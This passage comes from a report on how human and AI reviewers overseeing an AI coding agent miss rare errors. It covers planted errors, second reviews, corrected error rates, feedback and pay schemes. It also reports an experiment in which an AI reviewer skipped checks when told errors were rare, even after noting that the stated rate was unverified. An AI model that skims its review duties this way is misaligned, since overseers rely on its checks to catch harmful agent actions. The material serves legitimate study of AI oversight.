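| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 50% to 1%, the company saves almost 20 minutes per draft, but its finished work contains just as many errors. In this model, even a careful reviewer can miss 85% of errors. The company could reduce escapes by making errors quicker to find, since halving κ halves p†.

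In the model, the miss rate rises 50-fold as the error rate falls from 50% to 1%. The luggage volunteers' miss rate rose only about fourfold over the same range, so they missed fewer targets overall as targets became rarer. They may not have been weighing time against damage as the model assumes. The model also leaves out false alarms and shifts in the criterion, so it describes only the misses that come from spending less time.

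The constant escape rate depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the chance of having missed an error decays exponentially with search time. Under other search patterns, the escape rate changes as the agent improves. The second is that the reviewer always checks for the full planned time, even after finding an error. Lijo finds that if the reviewer instead stops at the first error, escapes rise slightly as the agent improves, from 0.60% of drafts at a 30% error rate to 0.84% at 2%. In that version, the share of approvals that contain a missed error is exactly p†, because the reviewer approves each draft when its remaining risk falls to p†.

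### When the reviewer doesn't pay for the damage

The model also assumes that the reviewer counts all the damage from a missed error, including damage to other people. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, their p† is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. They would stop checking once the agent's error rate fell below 10%, although the company would want them to continue until it fell below 0.85%.

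Paying for accuracy becomes an expensive way to close this gap as AI errors become rarer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study workers who can either check an AI's answers or simply submit them. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, even perfect checking raises a worker's accuracy only from 99% to 100%. They prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, sustaining a given level of effort requires pay to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Reducing that rate from 10% to 0.1% could therefore make the same effort 100 times as expensive. Under more elaborate payment rules that depend only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Paying workers to catch planted errors avoids this problem because the organisers decide how often those errors appear.

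Earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, also found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises as AI becomes more reliable. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which a modest reward for visible checking leads some workers to verify the AI's output instead of passing it on unchecked. Both results concern self-interested workers, so they don't show how conscientious reviewers would behave.

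### Reviewers who think the agent is safer than it is

Even a reviewer who counts all the damage has to know the error rate to choose the right checking time. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are lets ten times as many escape, provided they still do some checking. With the example's figures, they save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of about 34 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

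Reviewers who judge an agent by the errors they catch underestimate its error rate, because they see only p(1 − m). Suppose the true rate is 3% and the reviewer starts by knowing this. With the example's costs, they miss 28% of the errors and so observe a rate of about 2.2%. If they then adjust their checking to that figure, they miss 39% and observe 1.8%. If they keep adjusting this way, they eventually stop checking, although checking is still worthwhile at 3%. With these costs, this happens at any true error rate between 0.85% and 3.4%. Real reviewers may not update so mechanically, but some of the regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed stopped checking once a system seemed to be doing well.

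Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies' official filings. Each brief was either correct or had one wrong figure that Lijo had inserted. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

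When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than adjusting gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. A single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors, so partial checking had some value.

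Under this pattern, approved drafts would contain more errors as the agent improves. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. At 2%, skipping three quarters of the reviews would let through a projected 15 or so errors per 1,000 drafts, but none of the drafts in that condition contained an error. The constant escape rate is also untested, since nine lookups always found the error if there was one.

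In the test of over-trust, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure remained in 9 finished briefs, or 22.5% (95% confidence interval 10% to 35%). When the instructions gave the true rate for the same drafts, the reviewer made lookups for every draft and no wrong figure remained. If exactly 12 of the 40 drafts contained an error, understating the error rate raised the miss rate from zero to 75%.

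Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Across all versions of this test, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it. The misses came entirely from not looking up such a figure, and there was no sign that the reviewer required stronger evidence before calling a figure wrong.

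The experiment was small and tested one AI model. The model's instructions included exact costs, so it may simply have done the arithmetic. Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. People learn about an agent's reliability over time and rarely know what a missed error would cost, so they may switch less sharply between checking everything and checking nothing.

Some evidence suggests that people also make less effort when an AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua recorded which parts of job applications recruiters opened and how long they spent on them. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations whose quality varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time, made less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. Lijo's model predicts roughly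 constant accuracy for reviewers who know the error rate, so these recruiters may have trusted the better AI too much. They may also have had little personal reason to care about mistakes.

A company that wants to stop reviewing an agent has to show that the agent's error rate is below p†. By the rule of three, this takes about 3/p† audits that find no errors. In Lijo's example, that is 352 drafts if the auditors catch every error, or about 500 if they miss 30%. In the experiment, the AI model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If those briefs count as independent, its error rate was probably below 2.1%, and reviewing its work was not worth the cost. Lijo could establish this because a program compared every figure with the official filings. A company without such an answer key has to find out how many errors its auditors miss before it can conclude the same.

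## Measuring the miss rate with planted errors and second reviews

Most companies have no answer key like the one in *Counting the Bandages*. They have a log of interventions, and they can't calculate the miss rate from it, however long it is. Suppose a reviewer stops 7 real errors in 1,000 commands. The agent could have made 7 errors, 10 or 70, so the reviewer could have missed none, 3 or 63. The log would look the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, the company needs either errors it already knows about or a second review of the same commands.

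### How airports plant threats

Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item. If not, staff inspect the bag further. Airports usually add fake items to 1% to 4% of bags, and the EU requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the fake items.

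In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect how well people detect real threats. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

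It takes many plants to tell a good screener from a poor one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. On average, Buser and colleagues needed 125 plants per screener for a reliability of 0.7 and 214 for 0.8, the minimum they recommend if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years. By then the average catch rate had risen to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ.

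### Planting errors in an agent's work

A company can test the coding agent's reviewers in much the same way. It should first list the types of error it wants them to catch, including rare ones that would do serious harm. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended a large library of planted items that represent the real threats, and the same advice applies to planted coding errors.

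The list should also include omissions, such as a missing backup. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, so Litvak made subtler errors, often by deleting text. The best system then caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

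Next, the company has to make sure no planted error can do harm. Like Anthropic, it can show the planted command in place of the real one, record the decision and discard the planted command whatever the reviewer clicked. It can then show the real command. For a longer code change, it can add the faulty line to a copy that never reaches the live system.

The software should place planted errors at random points in the session and record the type of each error, how many commands the reviewer had already seen, how long the review took, and the decision. An overall average can hide a large decline within a session, such as the testers' fall from 17% to 5%. The company should also exclude planted errors from its count of the agent's own errors.

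Some of the planted commands should be harmless so that the company can measure the false alarm rate. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure it because the airport they studied recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

The number of plants needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. With n planted errors, the margin of error is about two standard errors:

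margin = 2 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Solving for n gives 4m(1 − m)/margin².

| Miss rate | Plants for a margin of 10 points | Plants for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 144 |
| 30% | 84 | 336 |
| 50% | 100 | 400 |

If 1% of reviews contain a planted error, 84 plants take 8,400 reviews and give one miss rate for the whole team. Separate figures for five types of error would take about five times as many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 16% to 30%, the company would need about 140 plants before the change and 140 after it. A small company will probably have to combine its reviewers' results and accept a rough figure.

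### Three ways that plants can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Buser and colleagues report that screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than of the planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 600 planted images rated by 51 screeners, who judged about a third unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no one would hide a weapon. The problem affected 65% of images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. A planted error may likewise look more natural in a long code change than as a command on its own.

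The most realistic planted errors are probably the agent's own past errors, with file names changed to fit the current task. But the company knows about those errors only because somebody noticed them, so they will include too few of the subtlest kind. A miss rate measured with planted errors is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It can still show whether reviewers are getting better or worse, provided the planted errors stay equally difficult.

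Planting errors also makes errors more common. Suppose the agent makes an error in 0.1% of commands and the company plants errors in another 1%. The reviewer now encounters errors in 1.1% of commands, eleven times as often as before. If misses follow the slope from the luggage experiment, the planting alone would lower the miss rate from about 44% to 30%. The company would then measure 30%, which is accurate while the planting continues. If it stopped the test after a month, the miss rate could climb back to 44%, and the log would not show the change.

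Planting fewer errors reduces this distortion. If 0.1% of commands contained planted errors, errors would be only twice as common as without planting, and on the same slope the miss rate would fall by about 4 points. However, the company would need 84,000 reviews to collect 84 planted errors. It may do better to keep planting errors permanently, as airports do, partly because the extra errors may help reviewers stay alert.

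Finally, reviewers may learn to recognise the plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start searching for signs of a fake image instead of for threats. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its planted images each year, and could not tell how much of the rise in catches came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. A company can check for familiarity by comparing how often reviewers catch new plants and reused ones. It can also ask a few people to pick out the plants from a mixture of planted and real errors. If they do much better than chance, the plants need to look more like real errors.

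Buser and colleagues describe a more dangerous habit, in which screeners who see only planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted item. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a suspicious command, so learning that the command is not a test should lead the reviewer to investigate rather than approve it.

### Estimating misses from a second review

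A second review uses the agent's real errors, so it avoids unrealistic planted errors. Two people review the same commands without seeing each other's decisions. Someone then checks everything either of them flagged and removes the false alarms. This leaves three counts: the errors the first reviewer caught (a), the errors the second caught (b), and the errors both caught (c).

Let E be the unknown total number of errors, and let the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of them. On average:

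a = (1 − m₁)E

b = (1 − m₂)E

If one reviewer's catching an error makes the other neither more nor less likely to catch it, then:

c = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)E

Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third cancels both catch rates:

E = ab/c

George Pólya suggested this formula in the 1970s for two people proofreading a text. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar had obtained the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate vital events such as births and deaths. Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) proves that when the proofreaders work independently, the estimate is unlikely to be off by much more than a multiple of the square root of the true number of errors, so it becomes more accurate, in percentage terms, as the number of errors grows.

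The counts also give each reviewer's miss rate. The second reviewer found b errors, of which the first caught c, so the first reviewer's estimated miss rate is 1 − c/b. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives (a − c)(b − c)/c as the estimated number of errors that both missed.

The method can be checked against Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. The AI classifier blocked 937, the testers blocked 143, and 137 were blocked by both, so the estimated total is 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or 978.

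| | Estimate from the overlap | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| Commands that both missed | 35 | 110 |
| Testers' miss rate | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Classifier's miss rate | 4.2% | 11.0% |

The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimated number of commands that both the testers and the classifier missed is less than a third of the true number. The classifier's estimated miss rate is also far too low. The testers caught few dangerous commands, and the classifier also caught most of those. If the two had been independent, both would have caught about 127 of the same commands instead of 137.

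The estimate can fall much further short when reviewers miss the same things. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. Two reviewers each catch 90% of the 60 obvious ones and 10% of the 40 subtle ones, so each catches 58, and about 49 of these are the same errors. The formula then gives a total of 69 and a miss rate of 16%, when the true miss rate is 42%. The reviewers' results overlap because some errors are hard for both of them, even though neither reviewer influences the other.

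In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several such estimators on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were again generally too low, and no estimator was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but even its estimates were typically 27% too low with three inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the resulting estimates are too low.

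A company should therefore choose a second reviewer likely to notice different things, such as a security specialist or an AI model. Litvak found that AI reviewers caught partly different errors, so that together they caught 93, while the best of them caught 71. Comparing their results would still have given no sign of the seven deletions that they all missed.

When errors are rare, second reviews must cover many commands. Estimating the first reviewer's miss rate to within 10 points requires the second reviewer to find about 84 real errors. If the second reviewer also misses 30%, the commands they both review must contain 120 errors, which takes 12,000 commands at an error rate of 1%, or 120,000 at 0.1%. With fewer commands, the reviewers may find no errors in common, and then the formula divides by zero. Planted errors become more useful as the agent improves, because the company decides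 how many there are.

Planted errors and second reviews both tend to underestimate the miss rate. If their estimates differ, the higher one is usually safer to use.

### Correcting the reported error rate

Once a company has estimates of m and f, it can work out the agent's true error rate from the reported one, or flag rate. Rearranging the earlier formula, p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, gives:

p = (flag rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

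This correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' output, and notes that it works only if the judge flags errors more often than acceptable answers.

In the late stage of the first coding example, the reviewer stopped 16 of 1,000 commands, a flag rate of 1.6%. With a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, the corrected error rate is (0.016 − 0.009) ÷ (1 − 0.3 − 0.009), or about 1%, which matches the true rate in the example.

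With so few flags, a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate changes the estimated error rate considerably. If the company assumed a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would estimate an error rate of 1.6%. At 1.5%, the estimate would be 0.15%, and at 1.7% it would be negative. Epitools' *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* explains that a negative result means the assumed rates don't fit the data. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, likewise warn that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty about the test's own error rates.

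Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, with r for the flag rate, it is:

variance of p = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/h + p² m(1 − m)/k] / (1 − m − f)²

Here n is the number of commands reviewed, h is the number of harmless plants used to measure f, and k is the number of planted errors used to measure m. Suppose the company reviewed 1,000 commands and used 500 harmless plants and 84 planted errors. The estimate is then 1% with a margin of about 1.6 points, so almost any rate below 2.6% remains plausible. Almost all of the variance comes from the small number of flags and the uncertain false alarm rate, while uncertainty about the miss rate contributes less than 1%.

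The company can remove the second problem by rechecking all 16 flagged commands, which takes little work. Dividing the 7 real errors by the catch rate, as before, gives the same estimate without using f, and the margin falls to about 0.75 points.

Rechecking helps less if the reviewer misses nearly everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With the testers' miss rate of 86.4% and an assumed false alarm rate of 3%, the denominator is about 0.11, so each extra flag in 1,000 commands would raise the estimated number of errors by more than nine.

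The correction also assumes that reviewers miss planted errors and real ones at the same rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI judge's accuracy on 164 pairs of review comments, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to doubt the assumption for human reviewers. If the company measured a miss rate of 16% in the middle stage and kept using it in the late stage, it would estimate 8.3 errors per 1,000 from 7 confirmed errors, instead of 10. The company therefore has to measure the miss rate again as the agent improves.

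### Warning signs in the log

Between measurements, a company can watch for signs that reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors. Each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals take less time | Reviewers know the code better, or the changes are simpler | Compare changes of similar length, and see whether reviewers miss more plants when they approve quickly |
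| Reviewers raise fewer false alarms | Reviewers are more skilled, or the agent's acceptable commands look less suspicious | See whether catches of planted errors have held steady |
| Reviewers catch fewer plants | The newer plants are harder | Use unseen plants that other reviewers have rated as equally difficult |
| A second reviewer finds a larger share of the errors among approved commands | The agent's remaining errors are subtler | Compare catch rates for the same type of error |

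A drop in false alarms can be the earliest warning that the miss rate is rising, because acceptable commands are so plentiful. Between the middle and late stages of the coding example, the false alarm rate falls from 3% to 0.9%. A manager who rechecked every flag could detect this drop after about 1,000 commands in each stage. Detecting the rise in the miss rate would take about 140 planted errors in each stage, or 14,000 reviews if 1% contained a planted error.

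A fall in false alarms is an improvement if reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably started to demand more evidence before they object. If they catch fewer while false alarms stay the same or rise, the errors have become harder to recognise or reviewers have stopped looking closely. Asking reviewers to be more suspicious would then mostly produce more false alarms.

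## Choosing measures that raise the catch rate

A company that knows its reviewers' catch rate can try to raise it by getting them to object on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. It can also try to improve their sensitivity, which doesn't necessarily produce more false alarms.

The extra false alarms can outweigh the extra catches. If the late-stage reviewer in the first coding example lowered their criterion by 0.3, they would catch about 8 errors per 1,000 commands instead of 7, but wrongly stop about 19 acceptable commands instead of 9. Gaining one catch for ten extra false alarms is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

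### Bursts of common targets

Many attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Peltier and Becker describe seven by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, which included having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, and mixing rare targets with common ones. Only one increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In that attempt, the experimenters interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

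Later researchers had little more success, according to Becker and colleagues. Some used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, but people searched no more thoroughly and missed rare targets as often as before. Filming people while they searched improved overall detection but didn't narrow the gap in detection between rare and common targets. A company might still want that improvement, since it cares more about how many errors reviewers catch than about the gap.

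In the bursts that worked, half the displays contained a target. After each answer, the display stayed on the screen with any target circled in red, and a message praised the person for finding it or told them they had missed it. During the rest of the search, targets were rare and people got no feedback.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tried the same idea on newly trained airport screeners in 2013. The screeners caught a larger share of threats in a fourth block, where half the bags contained one. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over to a fifth block, where threats were rare again. Practice may again explain part of the gain.

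Bursts probably work by changing how common people expect targets to be. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people base this estimate on the burst, because they get feedback only then, and keep it when targets become rare again.

Wolfe used data from the skin lesion app to examine how long the change lasts. Each block had 80 pictures, and people could start another block within minutes or return days later. After a block with feedback, people had a more liberal criterion in their next block if half the pictures had shown melanoma, and a more conservative one if only 20% had. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The shifts after feedback were small to moderate, and sensitivity barely changed.

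The shifts did not measurably shrink as the time between blocks grew, and they were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first half. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, but he doesn't know whether 80 pictures would influence a whole day's work or whether the effect would carry over from training to a real job.

A company could start each shift with 40 commands, 20 of them planted errors, and tell the reviewer after each decision whether it was right. During ordinary work, telling reviewers about errors they missed is still useful, but confirming every correct approval may do harm. Errors are rare then, so nearly all the feedback would be confirmations, and Wolfe's results suggest that this makes reviewers less willing to flag errors the next time they work.

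### Planted errors scattered through the work

Airports scatter planted threats through the day instead of presenting them in bursts. Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering planted targets, which they called "probe trials", also reduces misses.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each searched 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. They also did a second version that added 50 displays with feedback. For half the students, the extra displays came in one burst in the middle, and half of these displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays were scattered throughout, and all contained a T. Both arrangements raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

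The second experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. The 160 participants looked for a T among Ls and an O among Qs in the same displays, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its catch rate improved. When all the probes contained one letter, people got no better at finding the other.

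A third experiment, with 32 people and an eye tracker, helps explain why. This time 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other. Probes raised the overall catch rate from 68% to 76%. People looked first at items resembling the more common probe letter, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. They did not search more thoroughly, since they looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 items in empty displays with or without probes.

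Becker and colleagues conclude that probes guide attention and do not change the criterion. The eye tracking supports this better than the false alarm rates do. If people start with a false alarm rate of 1%, a slightly lower criterion could raise their catch rate from 68% to 76% while raising false alarms only to about 1.8%, an increase that would be easy to overlook. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate sensitivity and criterion in the usual way.

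People rarely mistake an L for a T, but they often disagree about whether a command is risky. Planted errors may therefore cause more false alarms among an agent's reviewers than they did in these experiments. The bursts in 2007 also caused more false alarms.

The last experiment tested whether probes need feedback. Among 81 people, probes raised the catch rate for the more frequently probed letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not significantly change the size of the benefit. The less frequently probed letter benefited only when people received feedback. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, especially on missed probes. Without it, people missed about 30% of the probes, and probes they didn't notice couldn't change how common targets seemed to them.

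### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Suppose the only errors a company plants are disabled tests. Its reviewers may learn to look at the test files first and get better at catching disabled tests, but no better at spotting an exposed password. The catch rate on planted errors would rise, and the company could wrongly conclude that its reviewers were catching more errors of every kind.

To detect this, the company could keep a few types of error out of its regular planting and feedback, and insert them only occasionally as a test. If reviewers get better at catching the regular types but not the reserved ones, the benefit is limited to the types they have practised. The company should then plant a wider range of errors and should not assume that the improved catch rate applies to errors it hasn't thought of.

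Planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly. In the 2007 experiment, people searched for guns and knives, and the weapons in the bursts differed from those in the rest of the search. Becker and colleagues think varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find everything in it, but nobody has established this. For a reviewer, the equivalent category might be "commands that can't be undone".

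The benefit may also depend on how many errors a company plants. In the first experiment, one in six displays was a probe, which gave people 20% more displays to search. Airports plant threats in a much smaller share of bags. Becker and colleagues cite a review reporting that detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. This suggests a smaller share can help, although airports also use planted threats to identify screeners who need more training.

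### Motivation and false feedback

Telling people that they miss too many targets can raise their catch rate. In Schwark, Sandry and colleagues' *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), people who were falsely told that they had missed targets then found more real ones, but also raised more false alarms.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes five experiments with untrained volunteers, with 20 people per group. In the first, people searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. They missed fewer cancers than a group with no feedback but raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Praise made no difference. In the second experiment,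 people read that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. Their false alarms rose, and their misses did not clearly fall.

Reviewers will probably stop trusting an employer who lies to them about their results. Planted errors let the employer give accurate feedback instead. If a reviewer misses 30% of them, the employer can show the reviewer that figure, preferably next to a false alarm rate measured with planted harmless items. Judging by the second experiment, showing the false alarm rate too may not keep false alarms down.

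The other three experiments tested encouragement. In one, people who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer letters than people who didn't, but they had also read a statement about why finding rare targets matters, so the signature may have contributed little. The same pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms. In the final experiment, people who read an emotional text about the harm of a wrong diagnosis and how their effort might help save lives missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral description of breast screening. Their criterion was more liberal, but they had no detectable increase in false alarms.

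A company could similarly show reviewers what happened after somebody approved a bad command. This takes almost no time or money, so it is worth trying even though the evidence comes from 40 volunteers in a single session. Nobody knows whether a reviewer would still respond to such a story after reading it every week for a year.

### Rewards and pay

Paying people more for finding rare targets can also draw their attention to them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for several kinds of target at once and found the more common kinds more reliably. Paying more for the rare kinds reduced this difference. A company could likewise give reviewers more credit for catching an exposed password than for catching a disabled test.

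Paying for correct results becomes impractical as the agent improves, because the pay needed to sustain effort rises in inverse proportion to its error rate, as Bastani and Cachon found. Suppose that checking a command takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents, that a checked error never gets through, and that an unchecked one always does. The company pays a reward whenever the result turns out to be correct. Checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the reward by p, the agent's error rate, so the reward has to be at least:

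reward = $0.50 / p

This comes to $5 per command at an error rate of 10%, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%. The company also has to pay it for almost every command, because the agent is usually right whether or not anyone checks.

Yin and colleagues' solution in 2026 was to pay reviewers for catching planted errors instead. If 5% of commands contain a planted error, a $10 bonus for each one caught gives the reviewer the same reason to check. The company pays an average of 50 cents per command, however rare the agent's own errors become. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real commands.

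A reviewer paid only for catches would earn the most by stopping every command, so the company also needs a fine for stopping harmless plants. Suppose it plants equal numbers of errors and harmless commands. If 1% of the agent's commands are errors and, using the costs discussed earlier, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the rarity of errors and their higher cost roughly cancel out, so the fine should equal the bonus. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the costs stay the same, the fine should be ten times the bonus, because the company now wants reviewers to demand more evidence before stopping a command. This calculation assumes that reviewers respond only to money, and there is no evidence on any of these payment schemes from people who review agents.

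### Slower answers and second looks

There is only weak evidence that making people wait before they answer prevents hasty errors. The 2007 experiments found no benefit. Accounts of other experiments, by Rich and colleagues, conflict. Caruso and colleagues cite them as evidence that a delay can reduce the criterion shift, while *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists them among the attempts that did little to help. A person can spend a compulsory ten-second wait without examining anything. An option to withdraw an approval takes less time and lets people directly correct hasty key presses, which Fleck and Mitroff found caused many of the misses in their experiment.

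Looking at the same material twice helps only with some misses. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, distinguish misses that happen by chance from those that tend to recur because of something about the display or the target. A second look would cut a reviewer's 30% miss rate to 9% if all the misses were due to chance, but only to about 14% if the reviewer could never spot 10% of the errors.

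Another option is to have people pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target is there. In Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues' *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. However, people then select an item even when there is no target, and somebody has to decide what to do with each selection. Becker and colleagues report that when Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to pick the most similar item and then say whether it was a target, the effect returned in the second answer.

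Reviewers could still use this method when a further check takes little time or money. A reviewer could mark the riskiest line in every code change, and the company could run an extra automated test on that line or send it to a specialist. The reviewer's opinion on whether the line is acceptable would then matter less.

### A second reviewer

Two independent reviewers can catch more errors with fewer false alarms than one reviewer who becomes more suspicious. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and wrongly stop 0.9% of acceptable commands, and either can stop a command. In 1,000 commands containing 10 errors, together they would catch about 9 errors and wrongly stop about 18 acceptable commands. A single reviewer who lowered their criterion enough to catch as many errors would wrongly stop about 60.

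Real pairs will do less well, because people tend to miss the same subtle errors. Each person may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. The experimental evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect, but they say it did not do so in 2007 work by Wolfe and colleagues.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) compared the two remedies and found that planting cases (catch trials) did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted cases may still be the better choice for a company with little money, because planting errors in 1% of reviews adds about 1% to the labour, while a second reviewer doubles it. A company that can afford a second reviewer for only some commands should assign one to those where a miss would do the most damage.

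### Filters that pass only suspicious cases to people

An automated filter can make errors more common among the actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, 100 of which are errors, and the filter flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the acceptable commands. The reviewer then sees only the 585 flagged commands, 90 of which are errors, so prevalence rises from 1% to about 15%.

If the reviewer's miss rate changed as it did in the luggage experiment, it would fall from 30% to about 14%. They would catch about 78 errors with about a seventeenth of the work, compared with 70 if they reviewed all 10,000 commands. This assumes that the flagged errors are no harder to judge than the rest.

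The benefit shrinks as the agent improves. With s for the share of errors that the filter flags and g for the share of acceptable commands it flags, prevalence among flagged commands is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)g)

If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1% and the filter stays the same, prevalence among flagged commands drops below 2%. To keep prevalence near 15%, the filter would have to flag about a tenth as many acceptable commands.

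The ten errors that the filter misses are a more serious problem. If nobody reads the unflagged commands, all ten get through. If someone does, only about 0.1% of the commands they read contain errors (10 in 9,415). The luggage results suggest a miss rate of about 44% at that prevalence. These errors are also probably harder to recognise than average, because they got past the filter, and the reviewer may trust the filter and read unflagged commands less carefully.

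Research on computer-aided detection programs shows that this trust can be harmful. These programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for a person to examine. In laboratory experiments, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people missed fewer cancers when the program marked the right place, but missed more and raised more false alarms when it did not. When people searched for a range of cancers with the program's help, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The overall catch rate can therefore be high even when people miss more of the cancers that the program fails to mark.

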